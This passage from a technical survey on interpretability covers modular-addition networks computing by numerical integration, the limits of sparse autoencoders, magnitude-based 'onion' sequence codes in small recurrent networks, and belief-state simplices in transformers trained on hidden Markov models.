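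ReLU neurons can double an angle because two ReLUs make an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Trained networks use many more neurons than this requires. Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of one network in which 44 hidden units served a single circle. They confirmed that the units together doubled the angle, but this did not explain why the network used so many or what determined their weights.

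Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the rule. They studied a one-layer transformer with fixed attention and 512 ReLU neurons, trained to add modulo 59. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, an angle that sets which midpoints it responds to most. Its input is proportional to

cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

and its weight to candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is therefore twice the input phase. The phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread all the way around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral over φ:

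∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c)

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. The curve's value at the neuron's phase gives the height, and the size of the neuron's weights gives the width.

To see why the integral comes out this way, we can write the ReLU of a cosine as a sum of plain waves:

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + ½ cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − (2/15π) cos 4x + …

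Here x is w(a+b)/2 + φ. The ReLU creates a cos 2x term, where 2x is w(a+b) + 2φ. The output weights vary with 2φ, so integrating over a full turn of φ cancels every other term. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is the same for every neuron at frequency w, so it multiplies the whole integral.

Five evenly spaced neurons are enough to add modulo 7 at frequency 1. This table shows what they do for 5 + 4 and for 0 + 2:

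| Input phase φ | Output phase 2φ | Input for 5 + 4 | Activation for 5 + 4 | Activation for 0 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | −0.56 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 72° | 144° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 144° | 288° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 216° | 72° | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 288° | 216° | −0.84 | 0 | 0.58 |

To score a candidate answer c, we multiply each activation by cos(wc + 2φ) and add the results. For 5 + 4, the candidates 0 to 6 score −0.12, 0.31, 0.51, 0.32, −0.11, −0.46 and −0.46, so 2 scores highest. For 0 + 2, the highest score is again for 2, at 0.35, and its neighbours each score 0.22. The two sums have the same answer but share no active neurons. Together, the five neurons give the right answer for all 49 pairs, though none of them detects a particular number or answer.

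The network has so few neurons that each one matters. Without the neuron at 144 degrees, it outputs 4 for 5 + 4. Yip's network has more than a hundred neurons for a typical frequency, so removing one neuron's rectangle should barely change the total. Deleting neurons from it one at a time would therefore be as misleading as deleting single circles from Rangamani's recurrent network.

### How well the integral fits trained networks

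In Yip's network, one frequency accounts for over 96 per cent of the variance in most neurons' inputs and over 98 per cent of the variance in their output weights. At frequency 12, the output phase is close to twice the input phase (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). The phases are less evenly spaced than in the five-neuron version. The gaps between neighbours average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as expected if the phases were placed at random.

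Yip and colleagues also checked whether the explanation could replace running the network on all 3,481 pairs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the curve can stray only a limited distance from the top of each rectangle. Adding up these limits, plus an allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled, bounds the error for every input at once. The work grows with the number of neurons and doesn't require a separate run for each pair. Replacing the integral with zero would give an error of 1, so any bound below 1 shows that the explanation contributes something.

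| Frequency | Actual relative error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are valid, but they are about ten or more times larger than the actual errors, even though this layer is one of the best understood in any trained network. They are loose because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for that.

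The clock formula fitted the network's final scores better (R² 0.98) than the pizza formula did (0.86), which seemed to contradict the pizza algorithm. Yip and colleagues traced the better fit to a second, weaker response that most neurons have at twice their main frequency. This response raises the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, where the main computation is weakest.

They then trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and 27 more had fewer than ten exceptions. In 78 of those 100, the phases closely followed the doubling pattern (R² above 0.9) at every main frequency, but only 54 had roughly evenly spread phases. The actual error stayed below 0.1 for 82 per cent of the frequencies in the 100 networks. Numerical integration is therefore the usual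 outcome of this training setup, though some networks fit the account poorly.

Other work finds the same pattern in networks without attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a 512-neuron ReLU network to add modulo 23 and again found doubled phases spread around the circle. They describe each neuron as a noisy voter whose errors cancel within the group. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports input weights closer to square waves than to cosines, with an output phase equal to the sum of the phases for a and b. This is the same rule, because when both inputs have the same phase, the sum is twice that phase. An idealised network built from only these phases reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, even when the phases came from a network whose own accuracy was 0.40 per cent because some of its training labels were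 wrong. The phases evidently encode the algorithm, whatever the exact shape of the weights.

### What an autoencoder would find in these neurons

The layer's inputs and outputs have a short description. At each frequency, the layer takes in a midpoint and outputs a point at twice the angle. The activations in between are samples of a function, and each neuron contributes to the integral as one rectangle contributes to the area under a curve, so a single neuron doesn't represent a concept on its own.

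Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* proposed training SAEs on structures that researchers already understand, including some that don't look like a set of directions. Jason Gross, who worked on the integral account with Yip, replied that he wasn't sure how an SAE would capture the pizza network even in theory. That network has so few free parameters that the frequencies, the order of the neurons and two scaling factors nearly determine the geometry of its activations, and Gross asked what an SAE could find there.

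The geometry suggests that a dictionary smaller than the layer itself could reconstruct every activation exactly, at least in an idealised version of Yip's network with four frequencies and no secondary responses. At each frequency, if two midpoints point the same way, as those for 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 do, the neurons respond in the same proportions and only the overall strength differs, so one latent can cover every pair whose midpoint has that direction. Modulo 59 there are 118 possible directions, two for each answer, so 4 × 118 = 472 latents would be enough, with four active at a time. An SAE's encoder could in principle separate these directions, but it would need large weights because neighbouring ones are only 3 degrees apart.

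These latents would be easy to label. In the version modulo 7, the latent for 231.4 degrees would be active on 5 + 4, 4 + 5, 3 + 6 and 6 + 3, so an obvious label would be "the answer is 2". It would be inactive on 0 + 2, 2 + 0 and 1 + 1, even though they also give 2, because their midpoints lie on the opposite side. These gaps come from the network, which uses different neurons for the two sides, though an analyst might blame the SAE for them.

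So an SAE could correctly show that the layer computes the answer, but its dictionary would present the layer as a table of answers, without the integral that produces them or the rule that would extend the table to a new modulus. Apollo Research asked for examples of spaces that SAEs can reconstruct perfectly but that are best thought of in some other way, and the idealised pizza network provides one.

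Training might not find even this dictionary. The network treats a + b and b + a almost identically, so there are 1,770 distinct pairs to reconstruct. A dictionary four times the layer's width, a common choice, has 2,048 latents, enough for one per pair. As with the lookup table for the embedding, using one latent per pair would lower the total strength, here by roughly half, if the encoder could tell the pairs apart. A small dictionary would have to cover each loop of directions coarsely, as with the circles. In real networks, the secondary responses also make the activation pattern depend on a − b, so 472 latents would not reconstruct it exactly.

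In the sum of waves above, the constant and cos x terms make up about 90 per cent of the activations' squared size. The output weights read only cos 2x, which makes up 9 per cent. An SAE could therefore reconstruct about 90 per cent of the squared size and still lose the answer completely. Running the network on the SAE's reconstructions would reveal the loss, because the network's answers would be wrong.

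Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains SAEs on a network known to use the pizza algorithm. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues came closest in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), where they trained SAEs on a 48-neuron network that adds modulo 53. The network multiplies its inputs a and b by separate weights before adding them, and nobody has shown that it uses the pizza algorithm. They calculated an effective number of features from how evenly the latents share the total activation. This number fell sharply when the network began to answer unseen pairs correctly, which they interpret as a switch from lookup tables to a compact rule. But they did not report what the latents responded to, and a coarser lookup table could also have lowered the number.

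*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, 2025) argues that an SAE's built-in assumptions determine which concepts it can reveal. That would explain an SAE producing a table of answers for these networks.

### Clock and pizza networks may share one geometry

Zhong and colleagues presented the clock and the pizza as different algorithms, with a network's width and how much it uses attention determining which one it learns. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that both kinds of network do the same thing. They observe that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to a cosine in a plus a cosine in b, each with its own phase. They proved that if the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all the neurons at one frequency lie in a two-dimensional disc, which is the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses. If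 the phases are independent, the inputs need four dimensions and form a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface that records positions on two circles separately. Adding the two positions flattens the torus into the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the phases across 703 trained models. Networks with ordinary attention, which had been thought to use the clock, had nearly equal phases, just like those with fixed attention. In Zhong's own published clock and pizza networks, two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the neurons' inputs at a given frequency. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, learned the torus. The team concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

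That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the theorem, which covers the inputs to the neurons but not how later weights use their outputs. Zhong and colleagues found a difference in the final scores, which depended on a − b much more in their pizza network than in their clock network. Still, scores are a poor way to tell algorithms apart, since the secondary responses made Yip's pizza network look like a clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* had already argued that the known methods are versions of one template.

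If the argument is right, the clock and pizza networks are not independent counterexamples to the assumptions behind SAEs. Numerical integration could also plausibly explain the missing step in Nanda's network, although Yip and colleagues tested it only with fixed attention. The argument does not affect the circles in the embeddings and output weights, so the one-direction assumption still fails there.

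### Autoencoders inside the MLP layers of language models

Researchers often train SAEs on the neurons inside a language model's MLP layers, as Bricken and colleagues did. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* repeated their experiment on another one-layer model and found that the SAE's directions were spread over many neurons. Superposition would produce that pattern, but so would a latent that covers one region of a joint computation like the pizza network's, so we cannot tell from the spread which is happening.

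The spread also makes it hard to trace how a layer computes something. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical latent combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They use transcoders, sparse networks trained to produce an MLP layer's output from its input without describing the neurons between. This suits the pizza network better, because its inputs and outputs are the parts that can be described briefly. But each unit in a transcoder also has only one direction, so the transcoder would probably replace the integral with another table of angles.

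We don't know how much of a language model's computation works like this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives some evidence that not all of it does. It reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, that about 100 of them can control a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, and that small groups encode steps such as finding the state a city is in. But one frequency group in Yip's network also has roughly a hundred neurons, so a small circuit can still consist of neurons that have no meaning individually. Yip and colleagues recognised the integral by comparing each neuron's input weights with its output weights, and an SAE trained on the activations never uses the output weights.

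## Small recurrent networks that store a sequence by magnitude

The addition networks break the assumption that each feature has one direction, because they use two directions for one feature. A network can also break it by storing several variables along one direction at different scales, like the two digits in 0.74. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024) found this kind of code in small networks that repeat a list of symbols.

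### The repeat task

The network reads between one and nine tokens, each chosen at random from 30 symbols. A special token then signals the start of the repeat phase, and the network has to output the same tokens in the same order. It can't access earlier tokens, so it has to keep everything it needs in its state, a vector of N numbers that it updates after every token. During the repeat phase, each token it outputs becomes its next input.

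The networks are gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state by mixing the old one with a new candidate:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here hₜ is the state after token t, and uₜ is the candidate, which the network computes from the token and the old state. The update gate zₜ is a list of N numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Where the gate is 1, the candidate replaces the old entry, and where it is 0, the old entry stays. The network also computes the gate from the token and the old state, so training determines when each entry can change.

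Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of six sizes, from N = 48 to N = 1,024, on a million sequences. On new sequences, the 48-unit network got the whole sequence right 95 per cent of the time, the 64-unit network 97 per cent, and the larger ones almost always.

### A subspace for each position, or for each pair

They first hypothesized that the network stores each position in a separate linear subspace of its state, so the same token would use different directions in third place than in fifth. To find these subspaces, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied coordinates between runs. Suppose the network has read P L Q N in one run and K R M S in another. Copying the coordinates for positions 1 and 3 from the second run into the first should make it output K L M N. They counted an intervention as successful only if every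 output token was correct.

This worked in the two largest networks and failed almost completely in the three smallest.

The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, which for K L M N are KL, LM and MN. Because its outputs are fed back to it, the network can output L, then find the pair that begins with L and output its second token, M. If a token is repeated, more than one pair can begin with it, so the network would also need some other mechanism. The intervention is the same as before, except that changing one token means replacing every pair that contains it. The intervention succeeded at 256 units and about half the time at 128, but it also failed in the two smallest networks.

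| Hidden size N | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The last row gives the accuracy of interventions based on a third hypothesis, which came from looking at the gates.

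### Position as scale

In the 1,024-unit network, individual gates closed abruptly at different positions. Each closure froze some entries of the state, which gave each position its own subspace. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together.

Suppose for simplicity that each candidate uₜ depends only on token t. Each token then enters the state multiplied by its gate, and every later update multiplies it by one minus that update's gate. If the gate gradually closes, with values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, three tokens end up with coefficients of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, so the first token has the largest. If the gate stayed at 0.5, the coefficients would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the most recent token would have the largest.

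We can round the scales to 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and use two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The list A B A then gives the state

1 × A + 0.1 × B + 0.01 × A = (1.01, 0.10)

To repeat the list, the network outputs the token with the largest coefficient, which is A. It then subtracts 1 × A, leaving (0.01, 0.10), so B is now the largest. Subtracting 0.1 × B leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the final A. The same procedure works for the other orders:

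| List | State | After removing the first token | After removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A | (1.01, 0.10) | (0.01, 0.10) | (0.01, 0) |
| A A B | (1.10, 0.01) | (0.10, 0.01) | (0, 0.01) |
| B A A | (0.11, 1.00) | (0.11, 0) | (0.01, 0) |

Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network peels off one layer at a time. It needs feedback to do this, since the token it has just output determines what to subtract. They also built a simple model by hand that works this way. Each scale is 0.4 times the one before, and a ratio below 0.5 guarantees that all the later tokens together are smaller than the current one. The model repeated lists perfectly in all five training runs.

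To test the idea in the trained GRUs, they changed the token at position j by adding a vector to the final state:

h′ = h + s ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with s = gγʲ + βj + b

The vectors e_new and e_old stand for the new and old tokens and are the same at every position. Only the scale s depends on position, mainly through the exponential term γʲ. The method learns the token vectors along with g, γ, β and b. When Csordás and colleagues removed the exponential by fixing γ and β at 1, accuracy fell to 21 per cent.

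The evidence for the onion code comes from the 48- and 64-unit networks, where this intervention worked and both linear ones failed. Its high scores in the large networks don't show that those networks use an onion code, because the intervention also works on subspaces. Each entry of s has its own decay rate, so the intervention can imitate gates that shut at different times.

### Which assumption fails

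The state is still a sum, so replacing B with A in second place adds 0.1 × (A − B), whatever the other tokens are. The intervention on the trained networks adds a vector that depends only on the position and the two tokens, so its success suggests that the sum assumption approximately holds in those networks too.

The one-direction assumption fails because "A in first place" and "A in third place" lie along the same direction. In the state for A B A, the single coefficient 1.01 encodes both, with a 1 for each place where A occurs and a 0 for the place where it doesn't.

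Lee and colleagues list the GRU result as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. It may also break Olah's conditions that features add and scale, depending on what we count as a feature. If the features are token-position pairs, they add in the onion code but do not scale, because making "A in second place" ten times larger turns it into "A in first place".

A defender could instead say that there are just 30 features, one per token, and that the strength of A is 1.01. Each strength then multiplies a fixed direction, as the hypothesis requires. But this preserves the hypothesis only by storing the order of the list in the digits of a number, and a dot product can't extract it from there. Olah considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can read off a feature's intensity with little noise, though he wasn't sure it belonged in the definition. Token-position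 pairs in an onion code would fail this condition.

Csordás and colleagues tested this by training probes to recover the whole list from the final state of the 64-unit network. A linear probe got 1 per cent of lists right, and a small nonlinear network got 4 per cent. A probe that outputs the largest token, subtracts it and repeats got 97 per cent. Their conclusion that decoding without feedback is impossible goes beyond this evidence, because a deep enough network could carry out all the subtractions internally. Linear probes are the usual tool for recovering information from a network's state, and a researcher who used only a linear probe here would probably have concluded that the state holds almost no record of the list.

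### Whether the code needs a narrow network

The most obvious objection is that the onion code appears alone only in the narrowest networks. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 token-position pairs, while the smallest network has 48 dimensions. An onion code needs only 30 distinguishable directions. Csordás and colleagues argue that language models could be under similar pressure to save space, because they represent very many features in a comparatively small residual stream.

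Their own control experiment complicates this explanation. They trained GRUs that received blank tokens during the repeat phase instead of their own outputs, so that peeling was not an option. At 64 units these networks still solved the task, and the results were very different:

| Test on 64-unit networks | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.37 |
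| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Scale for each position | 0.87 | 0.41 |

So 64 dimensions are enough for a mostly linear code, in which the 270 pairs must overlap as they do in superposition. Feedback allows the network to learn a different code. The control also shows that the search for subspaces can succeed in a network this small, so size alone does not explain why it fails in the networks with feedback. At 48 units the network without feedback did noticeably worse on the task, so width matters too. These results fit Garg and colleagues' distinction between features that some procedure can decode and features that one dot product can read, since a network that can decode step by step does not need the second kind.

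Language models also receive their own outputs as inputs. But a transformer's attention can read the activations for every earlier token, so the model has less need to pack a list into one vector. The model also has to retrieve items in whatever order the text requires, whereas the fifth token in an onion code can be read only after the first four have been removed. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction rules out the onion code as a general memory.

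Precision also limits how long a list the code can hold. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If scales shrink by a factor of 0.4, the ninth token's scale is 0.4⁸, or 0.0007, which would vanish when added to an entry near 1. With the factor of 0.1 in the example, even the fourth token would be lost. Yet Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs learned the code easily in bf16, possibly because many entries hold redundant copies. They don't know how long a list such a code can hold, but precision evidently didn't prevent it from holding nine tokens.

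### A spiral in a network that repeats words

The scale s has a separate value for each entry of the state, so it can change a token vector's direction as well as its magnitude. For example, if a token vector of (1, 1) at one position becomes (0.5, 0.1) at the next, its direction changes by 34 degrees. The success of the onion intervention therefore does not show that a token keeps exactly the same direction across positions.

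Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied an LSTM, another kind of gated recurrent network, that had learned to repeat 30,000 English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). They measured how much each phoneme changed the network's state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank at later positions, as in an onion code. But the direction of the change also depended on position. The same phoneme pushed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in almost perpendicular directions at distant ones.

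To check that the network relies on the rotation, they edited the state to replace one phoneme. When the edit should change a real word into a made-up one, the onion formula gave the right output 63 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a formula with a steadily shrinking scale and a rotation. The improvement came mostly from the fourth position onwards, where the scales are small and hard to tell apart. Copying a separate subspace for each position never worked. Adding the rotation to the original onion formula, whose scale need not shrink steadily, lowered accuracy slightly, so extra flexibility alone does not explain the improvement.

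This is a single network of one size, but its inputs are words, which are closer to real data than random lists are. The result is also slightly more favourable to SAEs. If a phoneme's early and late directions are nearly perpendicular, a dictionary can give them different latents, although neighbouring positions will still share one.

### State-space models and transformers

State-space models such as Mamba are language models that, like GRUs, compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) gives the update rule of Mamba-2, which multiplies the old state by a decay factor between 0 and 1 and adds a term for the new token. This rule can store tokens at different scales. But with a constant decay and equally strong inputs, the newest token would be the largest, so storing a list in the GRUs' order would require the model to write later tokens more weakly.

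The findings in these models look more mixed, and neither of the two results described here is a test for onion codes. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters recalled the start and end of a list better than the middle. Exponential decay favoured the recent items, but a small set of channels retained the early ones, and ablations confirmed that these channels matter. Dedicated channels resemble the large GRUs' solution more than the onion. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a Mamba-2 model reading a question about the Space Needle. A method for translating the recurrent state into words ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, although the prompt never named the city. The state therefore keeps earlier content readable,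 but the top layer of an onion would be readable too.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares SAEs trained on Mamba, a recurrent model, and Pythia, a transformer, and reports nearly identical latent geometry for 99.98 per cent of their middle-layer representations. This makes it harder to dismiss findings about recurrent models in general on the grounds that they are too different from transformers. But the SAEs would also match if both models had a magnitude code and both dictionaries gave each token one latent, so the comparison cannot settle whether either model has a magnitude code.

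A plain sum of two vectors loses their order, since a + b equals b + a. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* discusses matrix binding as a remedy, in which the network multiplies each vector by a different matrix before adding, so that order changes the directions. *Order by Scale* gives direct evidence of a simpler method in a small transformer made only of attention layers. When it had to copy an ordered pair, the network added the two vectors with unequal weights, so their relative sizes encoded which item came first. The researchers deliberately constrained the network and have yet to look for the mechanism in language models. Not all small transformers work this way. In *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a two-layer network that had to remember facts about several people combined directions for the person and the relation into an address for each fact.

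In larger language models, the available measurements are of the length of the whole activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes for various concepts on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Rescaling every activation to length 1 barely affected the probes, and probes given only the length performed close to chance. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that length still has some use, because changing it harmed subject-verb agreement more than changing the direction did. Changing the direction harmed overall prediction far more.

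These results are not evidence against magnitude codes, because the order is stored in the ratio between the coefficients, which rescaling preserves. For example, rescaling the states for A B A and A A B to length 1 gives about (0.995, 0.099) and (1.000, 0.009), which are still distinguishable. A language model could therefore store order by relative magnitude and still pass the test, though nobody has yet shown that one does.

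### Reading only whether a latent is on

Suppose an SAE has learned the right two directions for the example, A and B. Without a sparsity penalty, its latents for A B A, A A B and B A A would have the values in the table of states. Both latents are on in all three cases, so someone who records only which latents are on could tell that the list contains A and B, but not their order.

The penalty makes this worse. With λ = 0.1, the loss for a coefficient a and a latent f is (a − f)² + 0.1f, which is smallest at f = a − 0.05, or at zero if a is below 0.05. The code for A A B becomes (1.05, 0). The latent for B is now off even though B is in the list, yet the reconstruction still captures 99.8 per cent of the state's squared size. An autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction while losing every token after the second.

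A larger dictionary could recover some of the order. A single latent pointing along (1, 0.1) would reconstruct "A, then B" with a strength of about 1.005, whereas separate latents for A and B would need a total of 1.1, so the single latent would incur a smaller sparsity penalty. The active latent would then identify the first two tokens. But 30 symbols give 900 possible opening pairs and about 20 trillion sequences of nine, so this would work only for short openings.

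*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* tried the experiment on the pair-copying transformer. In one SAE, a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second, while 98 per cent of the latents had almost no correlation with this difference. Scaling this latent made the model swap the two items in 49.8 per cent of all outputs, and in 77.8 per cent of the outputs where the latent was active. The SAE had found the variable that the model uses for order, but the latent's value carried the information about order.

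Many routine uses of SAEs ignore how strongly a latent fires. Counting how often a latent fires, or which latents fire together, treats 0.1 and 1 as the same event. Labelling a latent from its strongest examples misses what it represents at lower values. Steering multiplies a latent to make a model express a concept more strongly. This assumes that a larger value means more of the same thing, but in these networks it can mean a different position in the sequence. Sampling examples at every strength, and scaling the latent in small steps while watching the output, would reveal where its meaning changes.

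## Probability estimates laid out as simplices in transformers trained on hidden Markov models

The GRUs only had to store tokens they had already read. A network that predicts text also benefits from estimating things it cannot read directly, such as whether a passage comes from an instruction manual or a forum post. Small transformers trained on artificial random processes represent such estimates as points in a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Researchers can calculate where each point should lie, so they can check how well an SAE describes an estimate made up of several probabilities.

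### Updating the probabilities of three hidden states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process with a fixed set of states. At each step it moves to a state, possibly the same one, and emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens, but if they know all the model's probabilities, they can calculate the probability of each state given the tokens so far. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state, or belief.

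The main example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) is a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits one token with probability 0.85 (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

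Before the first token, all three states are equally likely. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the second is B, the observer allows for a possible change of state, weights each state by how likely it is to emit B, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
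| Allow for a change of state | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiply by the probability of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divide by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

State 2 is now the most likely. State 1 is still much more likely than state 3, because the process rarely changes state and state 1 sometimes emits B.

The same calculation works for any HMM. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting the token x. If the row vector η is the old belief, the new one is

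η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries.

### Why the beliefs form a fractal in a triangle

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only two dimensions, so we can draw every belief about three states as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. The general name for this shape is a simplex, which is a line segment for two states, a tetrahedron for four, and a higher-dimensional shape for more.

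In Mess3, each token squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle near one corner. After a B, for example, the probability of state 2 is at least 0.37, whatever the belief was before. The same holds for the other two tokens and their states, so after the first token, no belief can lie in the middle of the triangle, where all three probabilities are below 0.37. The next token maps this gap to a smaller gap near one of the corners, and later tokens repeat this. The result is a fractal, a pattern with similar structure at every scale.

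Simpler processes give simpler patterns. A process that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit has only seven possible beliefs.

### Looking for the triangle inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. It never received the hidden states or the beliefs. For every possible input they then calculated the correct belief b, recorded the final activation a, a vector of 64 numbers, and used linear regression to fit

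b ≈ Wa + c

with one matrix W and one vector c for all inputs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression with 64 input variables is flexible enough that it might produce the fractal by overfitting. To check, Shai and colleagues fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the transformer's inputs, and it worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points all collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became sharper during the transformer's training.

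The network might instead represent only its prediction for the next token, which in Mess3 is enough to work out the belief. A second transformer, trained on a process called Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), tests this possibility. RRXOR emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore keeps information that it will need only for later tokens.

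But no single layer contained the full RRXOR geometry. It appeared only when the researchers joined the activations from all layers into one vector. An SAE trained on one layer, as most are, could not recover all of it.

A network can solve the task without this geometry. At a research hackathon, Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it predicted RRXOR perfectly, and its activations did not represent the beliefs linearly. We can derive from the theory which information a perfect predictor needs, but we can learn only from experiments whether a trained network stores it in a form that a linear method can read.

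Untrained transformers can also give a good linear fit, which weakens it as evidence of learning. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on four-state HMMs and could read the beliefs almost as well from untrained transformers with the same architecture. A linear map from the last four tokens did as well or better. The last few tokens probably determine most of the belief in these processes, and even random weights preserve information about them. Training made a large difference in a later experiment with a mixture of two sources, so this objection doesn't apply to every process.

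Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The belief error fell steadily along with the prediction error. In one run ten times longer still, the belief error eventually rose and then began to level off. The network seems to settle near the ideal beliefs without reaching them.

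### How attention approximates the update

An observer applying Bayes' rule updates its belief one token at a time, and each update depends on the previous belief. Attention instead reads all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the best estimate that such a sum can give. The estimate starts from the belief before any tokens and adds one correction per token. Each correction is the shift that the token would cause if it were the only one the observer had seen.

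In Mess3, a token's correction shrinks with every later step by a factor of 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. With x = 0.05 the factor is 0.85. For the sequence A, B, the estimate is

(0.333, 0.333, 0.333) + 0.85 × (0.517, −0.258, −0.258) + (−0.258, 0.517, −0.258) = (0.51, 0.63, −0.14)

The exact belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The sum ranks the states correctly but double-counts evidence and gives state 3 a negative probability.

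Piotrowski and colleagues found this kind of estimate in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the formula but differed from the true beliefs. The MLP then reshaped it to match the true beliefs. The attention weights depended almost entirely on how far back a token was and shrank with distance at the predicted rate. The match was closest when states emitted their preferred token 20 to 60 per cent of the time, so it would be looser for the settings in the example. *Constrained belief updates and geometric structures*, a follow-up post, extends the approach to RRXOR.

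The theory also predicted when a transformer would need a second attention head, which is a second set of attention weights. If x is above 1/3, the process is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay, so an A in the previous step is evidence against state 1 now. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, but attention weights cannot be negative. In this case, a transformer with one head failed to learn the right geometry. A transformer with two heads used one to add corrections and the other to subtract them.

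These experiments explain how the triangle arises and show that its shape depends on where in the network we measure the activations. SAEs trained on activations from before and after the same MLP would give different shapes for the same estimate.

### Independent processes in separate subspaces

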